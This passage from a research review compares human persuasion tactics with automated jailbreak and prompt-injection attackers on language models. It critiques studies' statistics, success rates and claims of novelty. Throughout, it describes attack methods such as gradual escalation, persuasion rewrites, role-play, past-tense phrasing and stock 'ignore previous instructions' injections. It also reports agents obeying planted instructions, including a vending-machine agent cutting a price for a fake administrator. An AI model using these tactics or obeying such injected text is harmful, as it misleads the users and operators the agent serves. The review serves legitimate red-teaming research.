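| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

In the middle column, answering a harmless factual question on the same topic first lowered compliance on all nine models. If drug requests work similarly, an earlier exchange alone cannot explain the commitment effect. The earlier answer probably has to resemble what the user asks for next, which fits both consistency and imitation as explanations.

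The last column is harder to explain as imitation. A model that copied its previous behaviour should refuse again after a refusal. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did refuse more often, but Opus 5 became more than twice as likely to comply, and three other Claude models also complied more. Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with what they specifically refused. A model that has declined to condemn a whole group of institutions can still offer one cautious opinion without contradicting itself. The only evidence for this explanation is the models' behaviour, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change.

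The results make a general ranking of principles look even less likely. On GPT-5 mini, commitment raised the share of drug requests it did not refuse by 33 points, from 32.7% to 65.8%. Door-in-the-face raised compliance with Jordan's questions by a statistically insignificant 5 points on GPT-5 mini and by 36.5 points on Opus 5. The requests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the effect changed sign between models even on identical questions.

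Jordan found no sign that the technique is useful as a jailbreak. It produced no significant gain on public benchmark requests that the models sometimes refused, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan changed 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. This shows that a milder request can get an answer without persuasion, although none of the 265 came from the clearly harmful part of the benchmarks. Some of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewrites had also softened the request in this way.

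### What reasoning changed

The average effect of the cues fell from 39 percentage points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model's size and lack of reasoning, and to the insult being an easier request. The easier request cannot explain much of the difference, because in 2025 the cues raised compliance with the drug request by 38 points, almost as much as with the insult.

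The role of reasoning is also uncertain. GPT-4o, like GPT-4o mini, does not reason before answering, yet it showed a rise of only 10 points in the pilot, even after the researchers excluded combinations with no room for an effect. The 2026 models also differed from GPT-4o mini in their safety training, and they received different prompts under a different scoring system. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without reasoning. The experiment still shows that reasoning does not make these three models immune to persuasion.

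The models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning before they answered. In the liking condition, for example, one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, and that a model may even state that time pressure will not work on it. They gave no figures for this in the interview. Recognition does not necessarily cause the refusal, because clumsy prompts may be both easier to recognise and less effective for other reasons.

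A tactic can also backfire when the model's reply shows no sign of recognizing it. Jordan collected 5,400 replies to requests that followed a larger, refused one. None mentioned a persuasion tactic, even those from models that complied less often when the technique was used. These were only the visible replies, however, and a model's private reasoning could have mentioned one.

Because models recognized the persuasion attempts, the researchers made their prompts subtler. In 2025, they had simply told the model it had 60 seconds to help. For the newer models, they placed the time limit in a long list of routine details so it would not look like pressure.

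The 16-point rise in the 2026 results is therefore the effect of cues that people had already adapted to newer models. Cruder cues based on the same principles would probably have had a smaller effect. The team argues that such tactics need no special expertise, but it included the psychologist who had defined the principles, and it still had to revise its wording after seeing how the models reacted.

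## What automated attackers choose from the human repertoire

In Meincke and colleagues' experiments, people decided which principle each prompt would use. Other researchers leave some of that decision to a program, which plans its own conversation or learns from earlier successes. Its choices could show which human tactics are most useful against language models, but they also depend on which tactics the designers suggested, what they rewarded and which targets the program was given.

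### Gradual escalation as a program

Some automated attacks use a tactic that their designers fixed in advance, which leaves little to choose. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which opens with a general question about a topic. Later messages refer back to the model's replies and ask for a little more each time. A companion tool, Crescendomation, automates the conversation.

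Two other attacks take their method and name from the foot-in-the-door technique. *Foot In The Door* (2024) explains jailbreaks using the psychological theory of cognitive consistency and proposes an automatic attack based on it. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack, also abbreviated FITD, in which an assistant model writes 12 requests that range from harmless to fully harmful, and the program adds smaller steps when the target refuses. With three attempts per request, the later attack succeeded on 94% of requests from JailbreakBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and 91% of those from HarmBench. Both figures are averages over seven models from 2024 or earlier.

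These results show that a program can carry out gradual escalation, but not that it would discover the technique on its own, because Weng and colleagues took the idea from the lawn-sign experiment. As with the commitment results, the target model may also simply be continuing the pattern of its earlier answers.

Crescendo's success rate varied widely in later tests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded on a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that acts on the model's internal states. In earlier tests, single-message attacks on this defence had an average success rate of 3.8%. The 54.2% is uncertain because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success. In a 2026 comparison on six newer models, Crescendo's success rate averaged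 15.7%.

### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave their attackers more freedom, with written instructions at the start and no help after that. Four reasoning models attacked nine targets, holding a separate ten-turn conversation with each target for each of 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

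The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as broken if any of the 36 pairings of an attacker with a target reached the top score. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 9.4% would be enough to produce that figure:

1 − (1 − 0.094)^36 ≈ 0.97

The rates for individual targets are more informative, although a request still counts as broken if any of the four attackers succeeded.

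| Target model | Requests broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |

Across these seven targets, 255 requests were broken, each in at least one conversation, so the true success rate per conversation was at least 10% (255 of 2,520). Claude 4 Sonnet's rate reflects only two broken requests, and the 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues gives its 95% confidence interval as 0.8% to 9.8%.

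The attackers' success rates also differed greatly. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or began to argue for safety.

When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than three of them. The conversations clearly drew out more harmful answers, but part of the increase may come from repetition, because each direct request had one chance on each target, while the attackers had 40 turns between them.

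### Tactics the instructions had suggested

Two research assistants read a sample of conversations and grouped the attackers' tactics into nine categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash added a tenth and then labelled all the attackers' messages. Flattery or other attempts to build rapport appeared in 85% of cases, educational or research framing in 69%, hypothetical framing in 66%, and dense technical jargon in 44%.

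The three tactics the attackers used most were all ones that Hagendorff and colleagues had suggested in the instructions. They had also suggested role-play and claims of authority and urgency, and told the attackers to start small and escalate. They conclude that the attackers mostly followed these suggestions and showed "little additional creativity". The clearest exception is jargon, which the instructions did not mention.

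The high overlap with human tactics is therefore weak evidence that programs would arrive at such tactics on their own. The evidence is weaker still because, in a control test by Hagendorff and colleagues, an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The full instructions covered planning and how to respond to refusals as well as suggested tactics, so the test does not isolate how much the tactics contributed.

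In another control, the researchers gave the full instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers. Only four of 900 replies to its messages received the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential for a successful attacker, but a single non-reasoning attacker is limited evidence for that. Reasoning is evidently not sufficient either, because replies to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had a lower average harm score (0.55) than replies to DeepSeek-V3 (0.89).

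The percentages show how often the attackers used each tactic, not how often it worked. They include messages from failed conversations, and a quarter of all the messages came from Qwen3 235B, which rarely succeeded. Flattery may be common simply because chat models tend to be friendly. Gemini labelled each message separately, so its labels miss gradual escalation, which Hagendorff and colleagues consider one of the main tactics.

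### A small model that learns which techniques to use

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) let success shape the attacker's choices. They started with Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, and gave it Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 persuasion techniques. On each of five turns, the attacker writes an analysis of the target's last reply, names a technique and writes a message, which is the only part the target sees.

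The attacker first learned this format from 5,686 conversations by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for harmful answers, with early ones worth more. Apart from a smaller reward for keeping to the format, a conversation earned the highest value of

*s* / *t*

where *t* is the number of the turn and *s* is the judge's estimated probability that the reply on that turn is harmful. A reply rated at 0.9 therefore earns 0.9 on the first turn but only 0.3 on the third. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each of four targets: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

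All four are small open models from 2024. The attackers succeeded on 87.3% of requests on average. Depending on the target, 63% to 71% of requests got a harmful answer on the first turn, so most successes were closer to a single persuasive message than to gradual persuasion. Some requests may have needed no persuasion, since an earlier version of Mistral 7B answered 46% of HarmBench's plain requests.

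Storytelling and logical appeal accounted for most successes on every target. Logical appeal was also among the most effective techniques in Zeng and colleagues' scan of GPT-3.5. Storytelling resembles the fictional settings that dominate human collections, although Zeng and colleagues classify it as persuasion. The learned preferences therefore partly match both the scan and the human collections.

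During reinforcement learning, the attacker was allowed to name techniques that were not on the list, but it never did so in 9,663 messages from the final tests. The list was in its instructions on every turn, and its practice conversations contained no other names, so it was unlikely to produce new ones.

The attacker's technique labels were mostly accurate. In a sample of 2,000 messages, two other language models both agreed with the label 85.7% of the time, and they rarely accepted deliberately false labels. The attacker named only one technique per message, although a message can contain several, as some of Zeng and colleagues' logical appeals did.

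### Frequent use and effectiveness

The attackers never used 13 of the 40 techniques:

- false information, false promises and rumours
- creating dependency, exploiting weakness, discouragement and social punishment
- reciprocity, compensation and loyalty appeals
- supply scarcity, priming and non-expert testimonial

Seven of these unused techniques are among the nine that Zeng and colleagues call unethical. Their absence reflects the attacker's preferences and is not evidence that manipulation by lies or pressure works poorly on models. Feng and colleagues warn against such inferences.

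Suppose an attacker tries storytelling 900 times and succeeds 450 times (50%), and tries an appeal to evidence 20 times and succeeds 14 times (70%). Storytelling then accounts for 97% of its successes, although the appeal to evidence has the higher success rate. An attacker that found storytelling first might never try the appeal to evidence often enough to discover that it works more often.

Automated attackers can leave an effective technique unused. PsychJail's attackers never tried priming in the final tests, although Mondal and colleagues found that it succeeded about 65% of the time on five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The absence of "reciprocity" is even less informative, because the attackers used "favour", the technique on this list that comes closest to Cialdini's principle.

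The design of the training may have discouraged other techniques. Foot-in-the-door needs at least two turns, and a success on the second turn receives half the reward of a success on the first. The practice conversations may matter too. To avoid favouring any technique, Feng and colleagues did not select them for success, but a technique that the larger model seldom used would still have been rare at the start of reinforcement learning.

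### How many techniques open a target

Attackers used some techniques more than others, so Feng and colleagues calculated how often each technique succeeded when no earlier attempt in the conversation had succeeded. They excluded any technique-target pair with fewer than 15 uses.

They also measured how widely each target's successes were spread across techniques, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

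Here *p* is the share of successful conversations in which a given technique produced the first harmful answer, and the sum runs over all techniques. If one technique produces every success, *H* is 0 bits. Two equally common techniques give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If storytelling produces 80% of successes and logical appeal 20%, *H* is about 0.72 bits.

The researchers then gave each target a tentative psychological profile:

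| Target model | Success when used | Entropy | Suggested profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Storytelling 47% | 1.08 bits | Narrative monoculture |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Storytelling 63%, logical appeal 47%, evidence 34% | 1.47 bits | Credibility-driven |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logical appeal 53%, storytelling 38%, evidence 10% | 1.56 bits | Rationalist |
| Mistral 7B | No single technique dominates | 1.78 bits | Broadly persuadable |

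Raising 2 to the power *H* converts these figures into an equivalent number of equally common techniques, about 2.1 for Gemma and 3.4 for Mistral. Even the broadest profile is narrow compared with a list of 40. Only Gemma's difference from the others is statistically clear, since the confidence intervals of the other three overlap.

Techniques that rely on commitment or a relationship, such as foot-in-the-door and alliance building, accounted for 30 of the 383 successes on Mistral (7.8%), compared with at most 2.5% of successes on any other target.

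Entropy depends on the attacker's habits as well as the target's weaknesses. If the attacker always used storytelling, the entropy would be 0 bits even for a target equally vulnerable to all 40 techniques. The success rates in the table avoid this problem, but they don't compare techniques on the same requests. Techniques used on later turns face the harder requests, for which the first message failed, and the attacker may have matched particular techniques to particular kinds of request.

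Feng and colleagues describe the profiles as conjectures. They propose an experiment that would assign techniques at random at the same point in a conversation and have a strong outside model write the messages. Until someone runs it, the label "rationalist" is particularly doubtful, because Llama's answers to "logical appeals" could depend on a claimed academic purpose rather than the logic.

### Profiles based on Cialdini's principles

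In an earlier study, *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) had an uncensored model rewrite each of 520 harmful requests once for each of Cialdini's seven principles. They sent the rewritten requests to six open models and ranked the principles by how specific and convincing the harmful answers were.

The comparison with plain requests favors the rewrites, because a request counted as broken if any of its seven rewrites succeeded. To correct for this, the fourth column of the table gives the highest success rate that could be expected from seven tries with the plain request, 1 − (1 − *q*)^7, where *q* is the plain success rate. The expected rate would be lower if some requests were harder than others.

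| Target model | Plain request | Any of seven rewrites | Maximum for seven plain tries | Strongest principle | Weakest principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 77.9% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% | Scarcity | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 13.9% | Authority | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81.4% | Unity | Reciprocity |
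| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5.3% | Authority | Reciprocity |

The rewrites did better than repetition alone could explain on Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, but on the other three models the gain could come entirely from having seven tries.

One study found scarcity to be the strongest principle overall, yet PsychJail's attackers never used supply scarcity. The studies tested different models and defined scarcity differently, but the contrast is another reason not to assume an unused technique is weak.

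Reciprocity came last on five of the six models, as it had in both of Meincke and colleagues' experiments. Commitment had been the strongest principle in their work, but here it ranked fifth or sixth on every model, probably because these were single messages and no target had granted a smaller request first.

This ranking is based on 520 rewrites for each principle, so it depends less on any one wording than Meincke and colleagues' results do. But a single model wrote all the rewrites and may have expressed some principles better than others, a limit Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues acknowledge.

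### Taking tactics away

*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, all released in 2025. Its program, BLUEPRINT, chooses from 18 "influence factors" in each of up to four turns and sets the conversation in a consistent invented situation. It tries up to 24 combinations of factors for each request, using those that scored well to find similar ones to try.

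BLUEPRINT succeeded on all 80 requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next 80B, and on 98.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded on fewer of the 80 requests with GPT-OSS 120B (34), GPT-5.1 (47) and GLM-4.7 (60, or 75%). Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 messages per request, but this includes only the messages in the conversation the program selected and excludes those sent during the search for it.

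Unlike the other studies, this one also tested what happens when the attacker loses part of its repertoire. The researchers removed one family of factors at a time and repeated the search on GLM-4.7:

| What the researchers removed | Examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 75.0% |
| Task and capability | Clear requirements, a limited task | 56.2% |
| Gain | An immediate benefit | 57.5% |
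| The invented situation | The user's role, the setting | 68.8% |
| Relationship | Warmth, reciprocity | 71.2% |
| Pressure | Urgency, consistency with earlier answers | 71.2% |
| Legitimacy and norms | Authority, social proof | 77.5% |

The first two removals reduced the number of successful requests by 15 and 14 out of 80. The other removals changed it by two to five, too few for firm conclusions. The most useful family mainly makes the task clear and manageable, so it is hardly persuasion in the strict sense. Authority and social proof seem to have been unnecessary on GLM-4.7. However, the program can substitute another family when one is missing, so a small drop does not prove that a tactic has no effect.

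The removals covered only one model, and the pattern may not hold for others. In conversations with GPT-OSS 120B, early appeals to legitimacy and norms were associated with a success rate 23 points higher, and early appeals to gain with a rate 41 points lower. On GLM-4.7, early appeals to gain were associated with a rate 13 points higher. These correlations come from conversations in which the program chose the factors, so they have the same weakness as PsychJail's profiles.

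### An attacker without a list of techniques

If human persuasion techniques give an automated attacker an important advantage, an attacker that was never given them should do clearly worse. In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker with no list of persuasion techniques to choose from. They rewarded it for getting a harmful final answer, avoiding refusals along the way and bringing the target's replies steadily closer to the topic of the request.

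In Feng and colleagues' comparison, TROJail succeeded on 86.2% of requests on average and PsychJail on 87.3%. These averages weight three benchmarks equally, although one has only 55 requests and another has 288. Counting every request equally narrows the gap from 1.1 to about 0.5 percentage points, or roughly 10 successes out of 2,172. On Llama 3.1 8B, TROJail did slightly better than PsychJail.

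Chance alone could produce such a small difference. PsychJail's rates all correspond to whole numbers of successes, as they would after a single run, while TROJail's rates fit an average of three runs. Feng and colleagues also seem to have copied their comparison figures instead of rerunning the other attacks, since the rates for nine older attacks match Xiong and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place.

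Xiong and colleagues trained an even simpler attacker, rewarding it only for the harmfulness of the final answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on about 434 of the 543 requests, compared with PsychJail's 436.

Feng and colleagues attribute PsychJail's performance to its psychological design, because its success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell when they removed parts of that design. Without the practice conversations, for example, the rate dropped from 93.0% to 66.5%. But none of these tests removed only the list of techniques, so they don't show that persuasion techniques make an attacker stronger.

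PAIR, which has no required list of principles, did better on five of the six models than all seven of Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues' rewrites combined. On Gemma 3, PAIR's success rate was 86%, compared with 30% for the rewrites. But PAIR could learn from the target's replies, so its lead may reflect the value of feedback more than the weakness of persuasion.

TROJail and PsychJail may have had close results because TROJail found other ways to get harmful answers, or because it learned to use stories, justifications and small steps without being given names for them. The second explanation would be much stronger evidence that human tactics predict automated ones than anything in PsychJail, which started with the human list. To find out which is right, researchers would need to label TROJail's messages with the same 40 techniques, plus a category for tactics that fit none of them.

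## Automated attackers that build their own list of strategies

TROJail learned to attack without a list of techniques, but it left no record of which tactics it used. Other programs name each tactic that seems to work, store it and use it again. Researchers can compare these stored tactics directly with human ones. A large overlap would be good evidence of coverage, as long as the designers had not supplied the tactics themselves.

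### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

The main example is *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its designers say it discovers strategies "from scratch", whereas WildTeaming starts with tactics taken from human prompts. As in PAIR, an attacker model writes prompts and a judge scores the target's answers for harmfulness. A summariser model compares two attempts at the same request and explains why one scored higher. It gives the difference a name and a one-sentence definition, which the program stores in a library with the better prompt. A strategy is therefore any change in wording that comes with a higher score, even an accidental one.

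The program files each strategy under the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that helped most in that situation and passes them to the attacker, which can use one or combine several. If none helped much, the program instructs the attacker to avoid them and try something else.

Liu, Li and colleagues built the library on 50 requests and then on the 400 requests in HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per request in each round. The library reached 73 strategies with Gemma 7B as the attacker and 56 with Llama 3 70B. With Llama as the attacker, the average success rate on eight models was 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for the best of five other attacks. These tests used requests that had also been used to build the library, but the success rate fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets. With Gemma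 as the attacker, the program succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude 2.

### Which strategies it found

The paper prints 15 strategies from Gemma's library. The table shows six of them, and the matches in the last column are interpretive.

| Program's name for the strategy | What the example prompt does | Closest human tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Fear-Driven Persuasion | Says other AI assistants have already answered, and warns of consequences for refusing | Social proof, threats |
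| Urgency-Induced Complexity | Sets a deadline in dense, formal language | Time pressure |
| Incentivized Scenario Illustration | Offers a pay rise for a full analysis | Favour |
| Scenario-Based Role Pacing | Casts the model as an engineer who has already solved the problem | Role-play |
| Embedded Hypnotic Commands | Places the question inside an unrelated description | Irrelevant details |
| Double Bind | Offers two options that both amount to compliance | None of Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques |

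Even embedded commands and the double bind have human precedents. According to the summariser's definitions, embedded commands come from conversational hypnosis and the double bind comes from "Social Engineering Persuasion". A strategy's name can also be misleading. "Prospective Imaginative Engagement" is supposed to ask the reader to picture a future scenario, but in its example the attacker claims that the model already explained the topic last week.

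Some of the overlap with human persuasion comes from the program's design. The researchers gave the summariser 40 ready-made strategy names it could use, all matching techniques on Zeng and colleagues' list. They did not show the attacker these names at the start, but from the first attempt they asked it to invent "unique persuasion methods". Later it received stored strategies by name, with examples to imitate. The many persuasion strategies in the library are therefore weak evidence that a program would arrive at persuasion unaided.

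Role-play is a better case because the library also contains "Scenario-Based Role Play" and "Hypothetical Scenarios", and neither is among the 40 names. The program therefore found the most common kind of move in the early human collections without its designers specifically suggesting it.

### Adding seven human-designed strategies

Liu, Li and colleagues also tested whether adding seven human strategies could improve the program. They added them either at the start, when the library was empty, or after the program had gone 3,000 iterations without finding anything new.

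| Attacker and target | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added after 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B against Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 70B against Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 7B against GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

As listed, success rose in every row, and it rose more when the strategies were added late. The third row's starting rate may be wrong, however, because it is 73.8% here but 83.8% in the paper's main results. If 83.8% is correct, success in that row fell by about nine points when the strategies were added at the start and by about two when they were added late. In the other three rows, adding them late raised success by four to five points, or about 17 to 20 of the 400 requests.

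The library also grew more when the researchers added their seven strategies late. It ended up with 12 to 14 more strategies than it had without them, compared with seven to nine more when they were added early. The researchers attribute this to a full library offering more strategies to combine with the new ones. But they report no run that continued for longer without human help, so extra searching could account for some of the late gain.

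The result suggests that the program stopped finding new strategies while there were still useful ones to find. A developer who took its library as a complete list of threats would have missed attacks that researchers had already published.

The test provides much weaker evidence about the public collections, because all seven strategies came from research papers. Four of them rely on ciphers, pictures made of text characters or a mixture of languages, and none is mainly persuasion. The 15 published strategies include no encodings, as expected of an attacker told to look for persuasion methods. Role-play prompts from Reddit would probably have added less, since the library already contained role-play.

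*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment against a stronger target, GPT-OSS 120B. It gave TAP, the attack that tries several revisions at once, descriptions and examples of catalogued strategies such as role-play, persuasion and output encoding. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the success rate on the 50 requests rose by 34.7 points from 57.7%. With Granite 3.3 8B, it rose by only 7.3 points, but from 88.7%, which left less room to improve. The added strategies eliminated about 82% of Llama's failures and 65% of Granite's, so both attackers had been leaving useful human tactics unused.

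### Human and machine-proposed libraries compared

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses published research to expand its library of attacks. One agent searches for recent papers on jailbreaking, chooses promising attacks, writes code for them and keeps those that pass a trial. It can also propose new attacks that combine ideas from several papers. A second agent chooses which attacks to apply to each request, based on what has worked before.

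The program starts with four attacks designed by people: PAIR, an attack that draws words as pictures made of text characters, a set of human-written jailbreaks, and a prompt by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the library on Llama 3.1 70B:

| Library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed attacks only | 78% |
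| Both | 82% |

The correct figure for the combined library is probably 82%, which appears in three of the paper's tables, although the text gives 86%. The differences between the libraries are small. If this comparison used the same 240 requests as the main experiment, the machine-proposed library succeeded on about seven more requests than the human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

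"Machine-proposed" also overstates how original these attacks are. The paper describes 13 of them and calls only two novel. One uses obscure cultural references, and the other hides the request in a logic puzzle. The rest include role-play, appeals to authority, emotional manipulation and past-tense phrasing, which the agent took from a 2024 paper. The cultural references succeeded 48% of the time on their own, compared with 63% for Pliny's prompt.

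Human attacks can also do better than 75%. Pliny's prompt combined with the text-picture attack, both from the human library, succeeded 83% of the time on the same model. The comparison therefore depends both on who invented the attacks and on how well the second agent chose among them.

### Tactics that automation is said to miss

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. In its review of earlier work, the paper also claims that some human discoveries "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines". It names three: attacks spread over several turns; past-tense phrasing, which asks how people did something instead of how to do it; and payload splitting,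 which divides a request into parts that look harmless separately. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also holds that people have an advantage, which it attributes to creativity and knowledge of the subject.

Panfilov and colleagues offer the claim as background rather than as an experimental result. They also say that existing automated attacks use past-tense phrasing and several turns, and that the attackers' instructions contain examples chosen by people. These statements are compatible if the tactics came from those examples, but then it is hard to know what the programs would have found without them.

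Automated attackers may miss attacks over several turns because of how their software is built. AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR and TAP send each attempt as a single message, so they cannot discover a tactic that needs a conversation. *AutoRISE* (2026) notes more generally that programs such as AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer add to their lists of strategies but do not change the code that turns a strategy into a prompt.

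Past-tense phrasing is a less clear example of a tactic that automation misses. AutoDAN-Turbo's example of "Scenario-Based Role Pacing" treats a device failure as a past event and asks how it happened. This is close to past-tense phrasing, although the summariser described the strategy differently. The paper that made the tactic known appeared in July 2024, a few months after the attacker model, Gemma 1.1 7B, so the model cannot have learned the tactic from that paper. One example is not enough to refute the claim that automation misses past-tense phrasing, but it shows that a program can use a tactic without listing it.

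### Recall or discovery

The main problem with all these comparisons is that the attacker models were almost certainly trained on human-written jailbreak prompts, research on jailbreaking and a great deal of text about persuasion. When such a model appears to discover role-play, it may be reproducing a strategy from its training text.

This may not matter much for predicting the next few attacks. If attackers mostly draw on human tactics, their attacks will resemble those in human collections, but the prediction becomes unreliable once an attacker has enough feedback to move beyond those tactics. If programs instead reach the same tactics independently, the overlap probably reflects weaknesses in the target models and should last longer.

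Training an attacker by reward does not guarantee that it will find new strategies, because reward can only reinforce what the attacker already tries. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers trained directly against Gemma 4 31B never succeeded on four difficult requests about drugs and nerve agents, because the model refused almost every early prompt. Training attackers first on a version of the target that rarely refused, then gradually restoring its refusals, produced at least some successes on all four requests, though the average rates ranged from under 1% to 50%. This method gives an attacker more opportunity to learn something new, but the attacker still starts with everything it remembers from earlier training.

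A controlled experiment would train two attacker models from scratch on the same text, except that one model's text would exclude jailbreak prompts and writing about them. Both would then attack the same targets with the same feedback and no list of strategies. People who did not know which attacker had written each prompt would label its tactics, with a category for anything unfamiliar. If only the attacker that had read about jailbreaks used rule-free personas, recall would be the likely explanation. If both used them, search can find the tactic without examples. Ordinary persuasion would remain hard to test, because removing every appeal to authority or sympathy from the training text would leave little human writing.

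An easier test would be to plant two equally serious weaknesses in a target model, one triggered by a familiar human tactic and the other by an arbitrary pattern no one has written about. An attacker that relies on memory should find the first much sooner. Researchers could also record which tactics the attacker tries before it receives any feedback and which it tries only afterward.

### Evidence from 2026

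*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this last kind, though it is not a controlled test. OpenAI trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, against defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker mostly used prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Early in training, it used stock phrases telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Later it began to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so the defender treated the planted instructions as if it had produced them itself.

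Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when their program found it, and that another team discovered it at about the same time. Its late appearance suggests that the program found it more by search than by recall. Because another team also found it, the weakness may be one that people and programs can discover independently. But GPT-5.5 may have been exposed to related tricks, and the study did not include a comparison attacker without that exposure.

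Claims of novelty also need checking against old collections. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with existing attack strategies and revises them, which raised the average success rate on HarmBench by 13.4 points. Its example of a novel result, presenting a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete, closely resembles "text continuation", a pattern in the early Jailbreak Chat prompts.

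GPT-Red, too, kept using familiar tactics after it had found a new one. In a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red used a simple appeal to authority, pretending to be a trusted administrator, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

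## Human and automated attackers on the same targets

GPT-Red's appeal to authority looks familiar, but its tactics alone don't show whether people attacking the same target would have done better or worked differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* provides the most direct comparison, using a public contest and an automated search run against the same AI agents in 2025.

The attacks in the contest were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants instructions in data the agent reads, such as a calendar entry. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, call the two "fundamentally different problems", although some attack strategies work for both. A jailbreak has to make a harmful request look acceptable, while an injection may ask for something ordinary,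 such as sending an email, and only has to look like an instruction the agent should follow.

### 29 shared scenarios

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed text into a web page, which inserted it into the data an agent was about to read, and then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle work such as email, calendars and travel bookings.

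The automated attacker was an evolutionary search that kept a pool of candidate injections. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some of them. The search then tried the new versions on the agent, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10 to distinguish near misses from complete failures.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the search. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 20 of the 29 (69%) within 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

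The 100% figure overstates the human advantage because it pools everyone's attempts. If 100 people try a scenario and each has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 99.4% of the time, and the group will have about an 84% chance of breaking all 29 scenarios. The automated search ran only once per scenario. If every run had a 69% chance of success, two independent runs would break 90% of the scenarios and three would break 97%. The real gain would be smaller if some scenarios were much harder than others, but the researchers expect restarts to help because results varied widely between runs. In their wider tests, the search usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, which also suggests a fresh start would help more than a longer run.

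The crowd also needed fewer queries, but this comparison has the same problem. The researchers counted the crowd as succeeding within a given number of queries if any one participant did. If 100 people each make 50 attempts, they make 5,000 in total, far more than the search's 800.

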